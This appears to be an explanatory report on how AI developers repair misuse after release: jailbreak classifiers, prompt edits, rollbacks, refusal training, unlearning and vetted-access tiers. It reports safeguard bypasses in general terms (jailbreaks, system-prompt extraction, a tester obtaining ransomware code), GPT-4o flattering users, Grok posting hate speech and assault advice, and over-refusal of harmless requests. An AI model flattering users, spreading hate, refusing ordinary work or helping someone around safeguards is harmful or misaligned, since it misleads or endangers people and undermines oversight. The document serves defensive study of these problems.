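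According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), expert testers still get past the safeguards of leading models within hours. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot after about six hours.

### Learning from one example

If determined testers will always find a jailbreak, repairing the classifier quickly matters as much as making it strong in the first place. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a developer could block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing only one or a few examples.

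"Rapid Response: Mitigating LLM Jailbreaks with a Few Examples" tested six families of attack that were current in 2024 on three models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small open-weight ones, each with a classifier reading the requests. For each family, the defence was given an example of a successful attack. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of it aimed at other harmful requests, a step the paper calls proliferation. The paper compared five ways of using the examples and their imitations to block further attacks.

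| Method | What the developer does | How it performed |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the classifier | Trains it further on the imitations and on harmless requests | Best on both the original attacks and variants |
| Text patterns | Has a model write patterns that match the attacks, then filters requests with them | Strong on the original attacks, much weaker on variants |
| Similarity model | Trains a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the requests | Weakened noticeably on variants |
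| Examples in the prompt | Shows the existing classifier the five most similar attacks before it judges a request | Held up better on variants than the two methods above |
| Added instruction | Appends protective text to each user's request | Gained little from more imitations |

Retraining the classifier on one example per attack family cut the success rate of the same attacks more than 240-fold. For variants modified in ways the defence had not seen, the cut was more than 15-fold. Much of the improvement came from adding imitations of the example attacks. Without imitations, the average success rate across both tests after retraining was 12%, and with 1,000 per family it was about 1.3%. Harmless users were little affected, because the team reset the classifier's threshold after retraining to keep the refusal rate roughly where it had been.

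The result depends on the developer noticing the attack. Peng and colleagues assume that later analysis can identify harmful answers after the model has given them, and they supplied the defence with the examples. In practice the developer would need to find examples through logs, a reward scheme or a researcher who reports them. Peng and colleagues also caution that the approach suits dangers in which each failure does limited damage, and is inadequate when a single answer can cause a disaster. They prepared their attack variants in advance, whereas a real attacker would study the new defence and look for whatever it had missed.

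Anthropic's later work suggests that retraining a classifier on new examples can't fix every weakness. Disguised attacks got past the classifiers in its 2025 design, which each read only the request or only the answer, so the team changed what the classifier reads. Staff can perhaps retrain a classifier in days, but a new design takes much longer to build and test. A developer would do well to have the classifier read the request and answer together from the start, so that an emergency repair needs only new examples.

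### The replacement classifier for Fable 5

Anthropic faced the same problem in practice in June 2026, when it had to repair Fable 5 to block the one technique in the Amazon report. It had already doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before launch. Within 18 days of the government's order, it had trained a classifier aimed at the reported behaviour. The technique now fails in over 99% of cases. In the rest, according to Anthropic, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, users see a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

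The training took at most 18 days and may have taken less, because Anthropic spent the same period reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. A developer under that much scrutiny probably needs about 18 days to restore a service.

Blocking over 99% is at least a hundredfold reduction, similar to the 2024 result for attacks the defence had already seen. The 2024 experiment also measured success rates for variants of those attacks, but Anthropic has not given a success rate for variants of the Amazon technique. That figure would matter more, because anyone who knew the original method also knew by 1 July that it had stopped working.

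The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The post gives no rate, so outsiders can't judge whether the tradeoff was worthwhile. In the 2024 experiment, refusals of harmless requests barely rose, probably because the attacks sought plainly harmful answers. The Amazon technique got the model to find flaws in code, which thousands of programmers ask for every day, so a classifier that blocks it must also affect ordinary work. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped blocking the discovery of vulnerabilities in source code but kept the block on developing exploits. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity and attributes part of the improvement to that change.

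## Changing the model's own refusals

A classifier doesn't change the model, so an attacker who gets past it faces only the refusals the model learned in training. A developer can strengthen those refusals within hours by editing the system prompt. Training the model to refuse more and releasing it as a new version takes longer because staff have to test the whole model again. Lasting methods for removing the dangerous knowledge, which might seem the most complete repair, work only while the developer is training a model from scratch.

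### Editing the system prompt

Editing the system prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so staff can write a new instruction, test it on a set of requests and deploy it the same day. If it makes things worse, they can delete it just as quickly.

The model may not follow the instruction, though, and a jailbreak that gets past months of training may well get past an added instruction too. Attackers may also learn the wording of a new rule, which can show them what the developer is worried about. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted ChatGPT's system prompt both before and after OpenAI corrected it in April 2025.

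The same instruction can also have different effects on different models. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) tested a range of defences on 1,000 harmless requests from real users and 200 harmless requests containing alarming words. One defence, Self-Reminder, adds a safety reminder to the prompt. With it in place, some models refused far more harmless requests than others. A developer that hosts several models therefore has to test a prompt edit on each of them.

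### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

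An OpenAI employee first attributed the problem to the system message, announcing that the original version had had unintended effects and that staff had found "an antidote" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The old message had told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. On 2 May, however, OpenAI attributed the problem mainly to training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. OpenAI says the prompt edit reduced "much of the negative impact", so some of the flattery probably remained until the company restored the earlier weights.

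Going back to an earlier version needs no training and little testing, because staff have already tested that version and watched people use it. But users lose whatever the update improved, which in this case included fresher data.

### Grok's posts in July 2025

On 8 July 2025, six months before the dispute over its image editing, Grok's public account on X posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (Saeedy, 2025) reports that Grok also gave a user advice on breaking into the home of Will Stancil, an attorney, and assaulting him.

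Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the software around the model added a set of out-of-date instructions. Staff noticed the offensive answers the next morning, and xAI disabled the account's replies at about 3 pm, 16 hours after the update. Staff then experimented with the instructions until they found the lines responsible. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people, another to reply like a human and be engaging, and a third to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which in a hateful thread meant adding to the hatred. xAI says staff deleted the instructions and then re-ran the posts and threads that had set off the offensive answers.

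Outsiders can check only part of this. Saeedy found that by 6 July xAI had rewritten Grok's published prompt to say that answers should not shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted that line on the night of 8 July, but the list of faulty lines it published three days later does not include it. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the revised prompts still contained a version of the line. Perhaps staff first removed the line they most suspected, then identified others after proper tests.

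xAI also spoke of changing the model. On the evening of 8 July, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), the company announced that it had acted to stop hate speech before Grok posted it and could quickly "update the model". It later blamed the instructions alone.

The fault in Grok 4, which xAI released that week, does seem to have been in the model. When users asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, it often searched for Elon Musk's posts first, although its prompt did not tell it to. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) described the behaviour on 11 July. Two days later xAI promised in the prompt to fix the underlying model, and by 15 July it had added an instruction to reason independently of Musk's and the company's stated beliefs. Another post by Willison (2025) quotes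 the announcement, which mentions only changes to prompts. He adds that xAI later added "even when asked" to one of the new instructions, which suggests that the first wording was incomplete.

| Fault | When it appeared | First correction | Further correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery by GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 24 to 25 April 2025 | New system prompt late on 27 April | Return to the earlier version from 28 April, over about 24 hours |
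| Grok's offensive replies on X | About 11 pm on 7 July 2025 | Replies off after 16 hours | Removal of the faulty instructions, which xAI explained on 11 July |
| Grok 4's searches for Musk's views | Reports by 11 July 2025 | Prompt changes by 15 July | A fix to the model, promised without a date |

Neither company was dealing with a catastrophic capability, but the corrections themselves would probably take about as long if one were involved. A developer can change a prompt within hours if it knows what to write, and can return to an earlier version of the model in about a day.

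These cases are a weaker guide to how long it would take to notice that a model was helping someone plan an attack. Grok's posts were public and ChatGPT's flattery was obvious to millions of users, yet OpenAI still needed two days of monitoring after the rollout. Someone planning an attack would want to keep the model's answers private.

Returning to an earlier version also helps only if that version was safe. The April update had introduced the flattery, so OpenAI could remove it by reverting the update. If a model has had a dangerous ability since launch, or a jailbreak works on every version, there is nothing safe to return to except a weaker model. An attacker would also keep trying to get around any new instruction until it failed, whereas ChatGPT's users were not trying to restore the flattery.

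### Training the model to refuse more

Staff change the refusals in the model's weights by training it on requests it should have refused, each paired with a suitable refusal. They usually mix in harmless requests with full answers so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

Staff then have to retest the whole model. OpenAI puts new versions of ChatGPT models through automated tests, hands-on use by experts, safety tests and a trial with a small number of users. The flattering version of GPT-4o did well in the automated tests, and the trial users liked it. Some experts felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured flattery, and OpenAI released it. A version trained to refuse more could also have an unexpected fault.

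OpenAI does not say how long one update takes. It released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. An urgent repair could be quicker, but only if staff shortened the tests or ran more of them at once.

In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) tried to repair one weakness in four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: a known way of rewording harmful requests that gets past refusals. They identified the small set of components in each model that the bypass depended on, adjusted those components temporarily while they trained the model to refuse, and then removed the adjustment. They compared this with ordinary refusal training at two settings, and the table gives the stronger one. The harmless requests come from a test of requests that only look dangerous.

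| Model | Bypass succeeds: before | After ordinary training | After ASGuard | Harmless requests refused: before | After ordinary training | After ASGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 42% | 3% | 8% | 28.9% | 80.3% | 66.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 51% | 0% | 8% | 12.9% | 98.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemma 2 | 38% | 0% | 19% | 70.5% | 94.9% | 88.0% |
| OLMo 2 | 28% | 8% | 9% | 43.5% | 91.8% | 69.2% |

Park and colleagues say their method minimises over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, and their combined score ranks it first on three of the four models. It does better than the ordinary training in the table, but its side effects are still severe. On Llama, across 1,000 bypass attempts and 1,000 harmless requests that look dangerous, the repair stops 340 attacks and refuses 379 more harmless requests. The trade-off would be worse in real use, where harmless requests are far more common.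 The repair also cut the success rates of two other known attacks on Llama, from 15% to 1% and from 30% to 13%, though a model that refuses more of everything would do better against most attacks.

Ordinary users would notice less than these figures imply. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* found that models consistently refused harmless requests containing alarming words more often than requests from real users. Refusals of harmless requests mainly affect people whose work involves such words, such as nurses asking about overdoses.

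Similar trouble appears in models that reason at length before answering. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that most models become markedly over-cautious after safety training. One existing method made models refuse harmful requests well but also refuse many harmless ones. Another led to fewer refusals of harmless requests but gave limited protection. The paper's own method did better on both counts, but models still refused a noticeable number of harmless requests in some settings.

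A model that refuses more isn't necessarily safer. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured how often 21 open-weight models refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. Across the models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). On one test, Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, while Qwen 2.5's rates were 0.8% and 0.16%. These figures compare models from different developers, so they don't contradict Park and colleagues, who found that pushing one model toward refusal made it refuse more harmful and harmless requests. The Qwen result shows that the tradeoff isn't fixed and that careful training can keep both errors low.

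Al Hasan and Biswas also found errors that an average would hide. Llama 3.1 refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. Its predecessor, Llama 3, refused to respond to a user who wrote only that they were proud to be Jewish. Staff who train a model to refuse hateful requests therefore need to check whether it also refuses harmless prompts from or about the people they mean to protect.

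*Safety for Whom?* (2026) tests changes in refusals on 1,539 pairs of requests kept out of the training data. The model should refuse one request in each pair and answer the other. The paper sensibly reports the two refusal rates separately, because a single combined score, like the one Park and colleagues use, can improve while one of the rates gets much worse.

### Refusal training compared with classifiers

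The evidence favours classifiers for an urgent repair. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) compared several defences on harmless requests. Deep Alignment, which trains a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer, often rejected 10% or more of them. The paper's own method checks the model's internal activations while it writes, much like Anthropic's probes, and rejected almost none. It also did better than separate guard models such as IBM's Granite Guardian.

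The researchers were testing their own method, but the comparison does not seem biased toward it. For Deep Alignment, they counted only the increase in refusals over the original model, while for the checking methods they counted a mistake if any of several checks during an answer raised a flag. Anthropic's experience is consistent with this result, since the refusals it trained into its main model did not carry over reliably to other kinds of text.

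Staff can also adjust a classifier's threshold in minutes if it blocks too much, whereas an over-cautious model needs another round of training. Refusal training is a poor first response, but it is still worth doing once a classifier is in place because it works on requests that the classifier misses.

### Removing the knowledge

Refusals leave dangerous knowledge in the model. Unlearning is further training that tries to remove that knowledge, for example by penalising correct answers on a chosen subject. If it worked, even a successful jailbreak could not extract the knowledge.

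In most tests the knowledge comes back. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, applied six common methods to an open-weight model, then briefly retrained it on the paper abstracts and computer code it was supposed to have forgotten. One method had lowered the model's accuracy on that material from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the setting, and the brief retraining raised it to about 77%. The model's internal representations had stayed largely intact, so the methods had mostly suppressed the information rather than deleted it. Retraining on the forgotten text itself is the worst case, and unrelated text restored the knowledge more slowly.

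People who use a hosted model can retrain it only if the developer offers fine-tuning, which the developer can switch off. But the removed knowledge can return without retraining. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) cites earlier work in which a small amount of relevant text in the conversation was enough to restore the knowledge.

The developer can also restore the knowledge by accident. According to *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated data brings back what current methods remove, so a routine update might undo the repair. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found that existing methods also fail when developers compress a model to 4 bits per weight to make it cheaper to run. Its experiments used multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, and the results might differ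 for open-ended answers. A developer that uses unlearning would therefore have to test for the removed knowledge after every update and in every compressed copy.

Xu and colleagues found that when a developer makes one removal request after another, the model often gets much worse at everything. A developer that tried to remove each new danger as it turned up could end up with a model that few people wanted to use.

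Leaving the knowledge out of the training data works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. They flagged suspicious documents with a list of keywords, and in one version a small classifier reviewed some of them. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training and did not measurably harm the models' other abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on biothreat-related text, whereas earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred steps.

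In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further. They filtered the text and also trained the model against the unwanted knowledge at intervals during the original training. With medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. These models are far smaller than those that developers host, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites evidence from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters that filtering works better as models grow.

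Neither method can repair a model already in service, because each requires training a new one. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone puts into the conversation, for instance through a search tool, as *Deep Ignorance* found. None of the defences in that study withstood an attack that combined supplying such information with retraining the model.

Legitimate users, including vaccine researchers, lose the knowledge as well. Some newer designs try to avoid this by confining a capability to particular parts of the model during the original training. The developer can then delete those parts or control who can use them. According to the protein-model paper, one such technique can produce two models, one that has the capability, for trusted users, and one that lacks it. But the developer has to choose which capability to confine before training begins,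 and so before it learns which one will cause trouble.

### Customers on an older version

A repair to the weights protects only the people whose requests go to the repaired version. Companies that build products on an API often pin them to a fixed version of the model by naming that version in every request, because they have tested their products with it and don't want its answers to change suddenly. When the developer releases a safer version, the old weights stay on the server under the old name, and the pinned products keep using them.

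A change to the system prompt may not reach these customers either, because companies that use the API normally write their own. OpenAI's repair in April 2025 applied to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which Willison describes as a custom model with its own series of updates. Pinning also protects customers from bad updates, since a company whose product used a fixed earlier version would have received neither the update that made the model flattering nor the repair.

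Attackers can avoid the correction by using the old version, and some look for such a workaround, as Zhipu did when it moved to an older Claude model. A weaker old version may offer them little, but one that is the same model without the new refusals has all the abilities the developer was trying to protect.

The developer can put a new classifier in front of every version, including the pinned ones, which is another reason to begin with a classifier. It can also redirect requests for the old version to the new one, or withdraw the old version on a set date. Redirecting everyone closes the gap at once but changes products that their makers haven't retested, perhaps including one that helps a hospital decide which patients to see first. If the danger is serious, the developer could block the affected capability on the old version immediately and give customers a few weeks to move to the new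 one.

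## Verifying identity and giving vetted users wider access

Blocking a capability for everyone also takes it away from people with good reasons to use it. Trusted access restores it to some of them after the developer has checked who they are. These checks matter most in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could lead to either a repair or a break-in. The developer can't tell which from the wording, so it looks for evidence about the person.

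### How a tiered scheme works

The engineer who asked a hosted model to look for flaws in her firm's code needs no special status under Anthropic's current rules. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the company's public models still review code, patch known flaws and find vulnerabilities in source code that the user owns. If she now wants the model to write a working exploit to prove that one of the flaws is real, the default safeguards block the request, and she has to apply for wider access.

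The engineer first proves her identity. Under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, an individual shows a physical government-issued identity document, such as a passport, and may have to take a live selfie. Someone applying on behalf of a company also gives its legal name, address and registration number. The engineer then describes her work, and for riskier kinds of work she must support her description with certificates, accreditations or past reports. Finally, she must show that her account is hard to steal, because anyone who took it over would gain the same access.

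When a developer approves a user for wider access, it relaxes the safeguards for that user's account. The server checks the account first, so it can look up the user's access tier and apply a more lenient setting to the rest of the request. Anthropic varies the safeguards on the same models in this way. OpenAI does too, and it also trains separate versions of its models that refuse less. Training and testing a permissive model takes time, so only the lenient setting, which needs no new weights, is much use in the first days after a problem is discovered.

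When the developer approves the engineer, it can't know what she will do next month, so it logs her work, reviews suspicious activity and reserves the power to narrow or withdraw her access.

*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) compares vetted-access schemes with the know-your-customer rules for banks. A bank verifies who is opening an account, learns what that customer normally does and examines riskier customers more closely. Helton, who does red-team work, treats offensive security research as the AI industry's equivalent of a risky customer.

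### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic introduced the Cyber Verification Program in April 2026, alongside Claude Opus 4.7, with a single level of access. The programme covered only the Opus and Sonnet models, while Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to the stronger Mythos models. On 6 October Anthropic merged the two programmes into one with three tiers, and Glasswing's members moved to the highest.

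| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking whether vulnerabilities are real | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, writing exploits and offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
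| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but reviews now take longer | None |

Every tier includes the Mythos models from 5.1 onwards. Anthropic prohibits some activity in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data, attacks that knock services offline and physical damage. It also warns approved users that the safeguards will sometimes block work they are allowed to do.

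The seat limits apply to people, and each of the organisation's administrators takes up a seat in the developer console. A company that exceeds its limit there loses the programme's access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. In the two higher tiers, a company can add only members of the team named in its application. Anthropic expects most operators of critical infrastructure to need only Defense Access, and running a power station does not by itself qualify a company for Specialized Access.

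Red Team Access requires the most detailed evidence. A testing firm needs one recognised credential, such as an accreditation or credit for a recently catalogued vulnerability. A small firm without one can qualify if it has been registered for a year, publishes information about its testing services, employs two testers with offensive security certificates and supplies a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past twelve months. A company's own red team must document the company's security programme and the team's skills, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check, such as a public register, and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile. Applicants for Specialized Access also explain what they cannot do in the tier below, and Anthropic reviews their applications together with the US government.

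Higher tiers have stricter security requirements. Defense Access initially required a second proof of identity at login and replacement of API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 it also requires a login that a fake website cannot capture, and it no longer allows static or long-lived keys. Anthropic recommends replacing them with temporary credentials, which a program receives after proving its identity to its own cloud provider. The two higher tiers also require company-controlled devices, background checks on staff and limits on outgoing network connections. In Anthropic's developer console, these two tiers work only with API keys turned off.

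Approval normally covers only a company's own systems. A security firm that wants to use Claude for clients needs a separate approval for each service, which takes about a week. Its staff can run the model and deliver finished work, or it can build a defensive product whose users never prompt the model directly. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let users prompt the model directly.

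The programme also requires data retention, unless an organisation already has an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models. This requirement excludes most customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that does not yet let Anthropic's staff review flagged conversations.

### OpenAI from Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated process, and a limited set of organisations could use more permissive models.

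Ten weeks later, in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI announced that it was extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It added higher tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. The highest gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security tasks and to analyse compiled programs without their source code.

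In May OpenAI added GPT-5.5-Cyber for people who defend critical infrastructure. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that OpenAI trained the model mainly to be more permissive, not more capable. In its examples, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to demonstrate a published flaw and offered a harmless alternative, while GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote the demonstration. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined to run the demonstration against a live system, but GPT-5.5-Cyber ran it. The prompt gave only the system's address, with no proof that the user owned it, so OpenAI was relying on its earlier vetting of the user.

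In August OpenAI renamed the programme Daybreak and created two tiers. SiliconANGLE describes Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most defenders and Daybreak Red as the tier for harder tasks, such as checking whether attackers could exploit a newly discovered vulnerability. The access each tier gives now depends on the model, according to OpenAI's help pages.

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
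|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
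| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Daybreak Blue gives users no benefit on OpenAI's newest models. Anthropic gives users in its lowest tier the newest models but limits the work they may do with them. OpenAI's approach is safer if its safeguards cannot reliably separate defensive from offensive work on a very capable model. Anthropic's is more useful to an ordinary security team if its classifiers can make that distinction.

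Only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red, as with Anthropic's two higher tiers. The wider access stays off until an administrator turns it on, and in OpenAI's coding tool the user must turn it on too. Engineers doing routine work therefore keep the ordinary safeguards, which protects against accidents. Customers may not resell their access or build it into their own products, but approved security companies can use the models for clients through a partner programme. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare among the partners, who keep control of the model and pass on only the results.

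### The life sciences

OpenAI is more selective in biology, where misuse could kill far more people. It has a trusted-access programme, Rosalind, for its strongest life-science capabilities, and it also runs the *Life Science Research Special Access Program* for selected institutions that already have service agreements with it. OpenAI reviews each institution's biosafety, security and intended work. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on subjects that could serve medicine or weapons, but OpenAI still blocks answers associated with making weapons. Institutions request an application from their account representative, so a researcher without a contract has no obvious way to apply.

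Anthropic also allows trusted users exemptions from its protections against biological weapons. Approval in the cyber programme does not count toward a biology exemption, because the biology safeguards apply in full in all three cyber tiers. This separation is sensible, since a certificate in penetration testing is not evidence that someone can handle a pathogen safely.

### How fast a developer can use it after a discovery

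If a developer with a working system for vetting users learns that its public model writes dangerous exploits, it can block exploit writing by default and exempt approved red teams, who would hardly notice the change. The classifier has to recognise exploit writing to block it, so exempting some users should add little work. Access changes also take effect quickly. OpenAI tells API customers to allow up to 15 minutes for a change in Daybreak access.

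Everyone else has to apply, and an emergency would bring many applications at once. In an invented example, a developer receives 250 applications a day and can review 300, which leaves spare capacity for 50. If a new restriction prompts 5,000 extra applications, reviewers need 100 days to clear the backlog. Doubling the review staff would raise spare capacity to 350 a day and shorten that to about two weeks. The longer waits for Red Team Access, which Anthropic attributes to high demand, suggest that backlogs can form even without an emergency.

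Automated identity checks shorten the queue, but they are less useful for checking an applicant's purpose, which usually requires a person to read the evidence. A developer short of time could therefore restore the less dangerous uses after an identity check alone, and the rest once staff have reviewed the evidence. Anthropic does something similar by giving eligible Red Team applicants Defense Access while they wait.

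Building a scheme from nothing takes much longer. Anthropic already had a verification programme on 21 August, when SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* reported its plan to expand it in the coming weeks. The new tiers opened 46 days later. Raising the requirements for existing members is also slow. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that individual members had until 1 September to obtain a physical security key. OpenAI's help page later gave the date as 1 October, so the company seems to have extended the deadline by a month.

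A basic version could be ready sooner. The programme that Helton joined in April began with a form linked from the error message and approved the application within a few days, but Helton found the vetting weak.

Even a well-run scheme may not have collected the information an emergency requires, as Anthropic found in June when the government's order depended on its users' nationality. A developer can partly prepare by deciding in advance which facts about its users it might need, but collecting all of them would intrude on far more people than any one emergency is likely to involve.

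If attackers find a universal jailbreak, the developer could restrict the whole model to verified users instead of withdrawing it. This would keep it available to those most likely to need it for defence, but cut off nearly everybody else. OpenAI spoke of thousands of verified individuals, while Anthropic spoke of hundreds of millions of people using Fable 5. Verification is therefore a much better way to restrict a single capability than a whole model.

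### Whether a developer has done this after release

There is no clear public example of OpenAI or Anthropic taking a capability that was open to everyone in a released model and reserving it for verified users. Both companies restricted access when they introduced new models, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic with Mythos Preview. Anthropic explained in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release such a model generally. Fable 5 blocked dual-use cyber work from launch, so the later tiers widened access to that work without removing anything the public already had.

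When Anthropic repaired Fable 5 in June, it applied the new classifier to every user, with no exception for vetted ones. When it released Fable 5.1, it also lifted the block on finding vulnerabilities in source code for everyone.

Users lost some abilities when they moved to a new version. Helton ran into Opus 4.7's new safeguards after asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, about options in an ordinary programming utility. The error message linked to the verification form and suggested switching to an older Sonnet model if the refusals continued. People who upgraded therefore had to verify themselves for some work, while anyone, including an attacker, could keep using the older model.

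X came closer to vetted access in January 2026, when it limited Grok's image creation to paying customers, but it did not check who they were or why they wanted the images. The case shows that a company can restrict an existing feature to certain users within days, but it is poor evidence about proper vetting.

OpenAI required people whose accounts looked suspicious to verify their identity before they could use GPT-5.3-Codex again. It had announced this rule at launch, and the rule addressed suspicious individual accounts, not a newly discovered danger in the model.

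Estimates of how well this correction works after a discovery are inferred from schemes that developers built in calmer conditions. Customers who depend on a capability would probably resent losing it much more than those who never had it, and many would apply for access on the same day.

### What verification stops

The attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign got Claude's help partly by claiming to work for security firms. With a verification scheme, safeguards can ignore such claims because real security firms can prove who they are another way. This removes one of the easiest ways to deceive a model. It also stops people who want to stay anonymous and makes bans harder to evade.

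To measure how much its tiers change what a model will do, Anthropic ran Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a test in which a model has to plan and carry out multi-stage cyber operations. The model made five attempts at each of ten challenges under each setting. Help Net Security reports the results.

| Access | Trials | Trials with a block | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
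| Defense Access | 50 | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 50 | 0 | 34 |

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model completed 67.6% of trials with no safeguards, practically the same as the 68% it completed with Red Team Access. For operations of this kind, the classifiers no longer protect anyone once Anthropic has approved the user, so protection depends on vetting and monitoring.

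The Defense figure is less precise. Four successes in 50 are consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 19%, and the successes may all have come from the easiest challenges. If an attacker had an independent 8% chance on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be more than even. But repeated blocks on a verified account ought to attract a reviewer's attention, which is an advantage over an anonymous account.

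To illustrate the risk with partly invented numbers, suppose 10,000 people apply for Red Team Access and 20 of them plan an attack. Vetting rejects 80% of the attackers and 10% of the honest applicants, leaving 4 attackers and 8,982 honest users with access. Each attacker tries one operation with a 68% chance of success.

| Policy | Honest applicants with access | Attackers with access | Expected successful operations |
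|---|---|---|---|
| Open to everyone | 9,980 | 20 | 13.6 |
| Verified users only | 8,982 | 4 | 2.7 |
| Blocked for everyone | 0 | 0 | Close to 0 |

In this example, vetting catches 80% of attackers, so verification removes 80% of the risk of open access. Compared with blocking everyone, it adds risk but lets nearly 9,000 defenders use the model for their work. The developer has to decide whether that work prevents more than 2.7 successful attacks. The scheme also turns away 998 honest applicants to stop 16 attackers, or about 62 for each attacker.

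### Stolen accounts, insiders and false fronts

Approval makes an account more valuable to thieves, and the security conditions reduce this danger without removing it. One attacker used a stolen API key for three weeks. Replacing keys weekly would have cut that to at most one week, but it would not have stopped the group that took over a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic's December rules address this gap by ending the use of static keys. OpenAI's physical security keys serve a similar purpose, because a thief who has the password still cannot copy the credential remotely.

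Renting out an account is harder to prevent, because the rightful owner cooperates and can pass every check. Neither company allows approved customers to resell their access, but each has to detect resale from how an account is used. This may be easier in these programmes than among ordinary accounts, because the developer knows what work the customer said it would do.

Insiders have also passed the checks. Seat limits reduce their number, and a company on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can limit access to particular roles. On a Team plan, approval covers everyone in the organisation, so a small company might give its accountant the same access as its security engineer. Prohibitions within a tier may also fail. Helton was approved for dual-use work that excluded ransomware, then got Claude Code to write some. Helton is a legitimate tester who published the result, and Anthropic has since redesigned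 the programme, but the episode shows that this boundary was weak in April.

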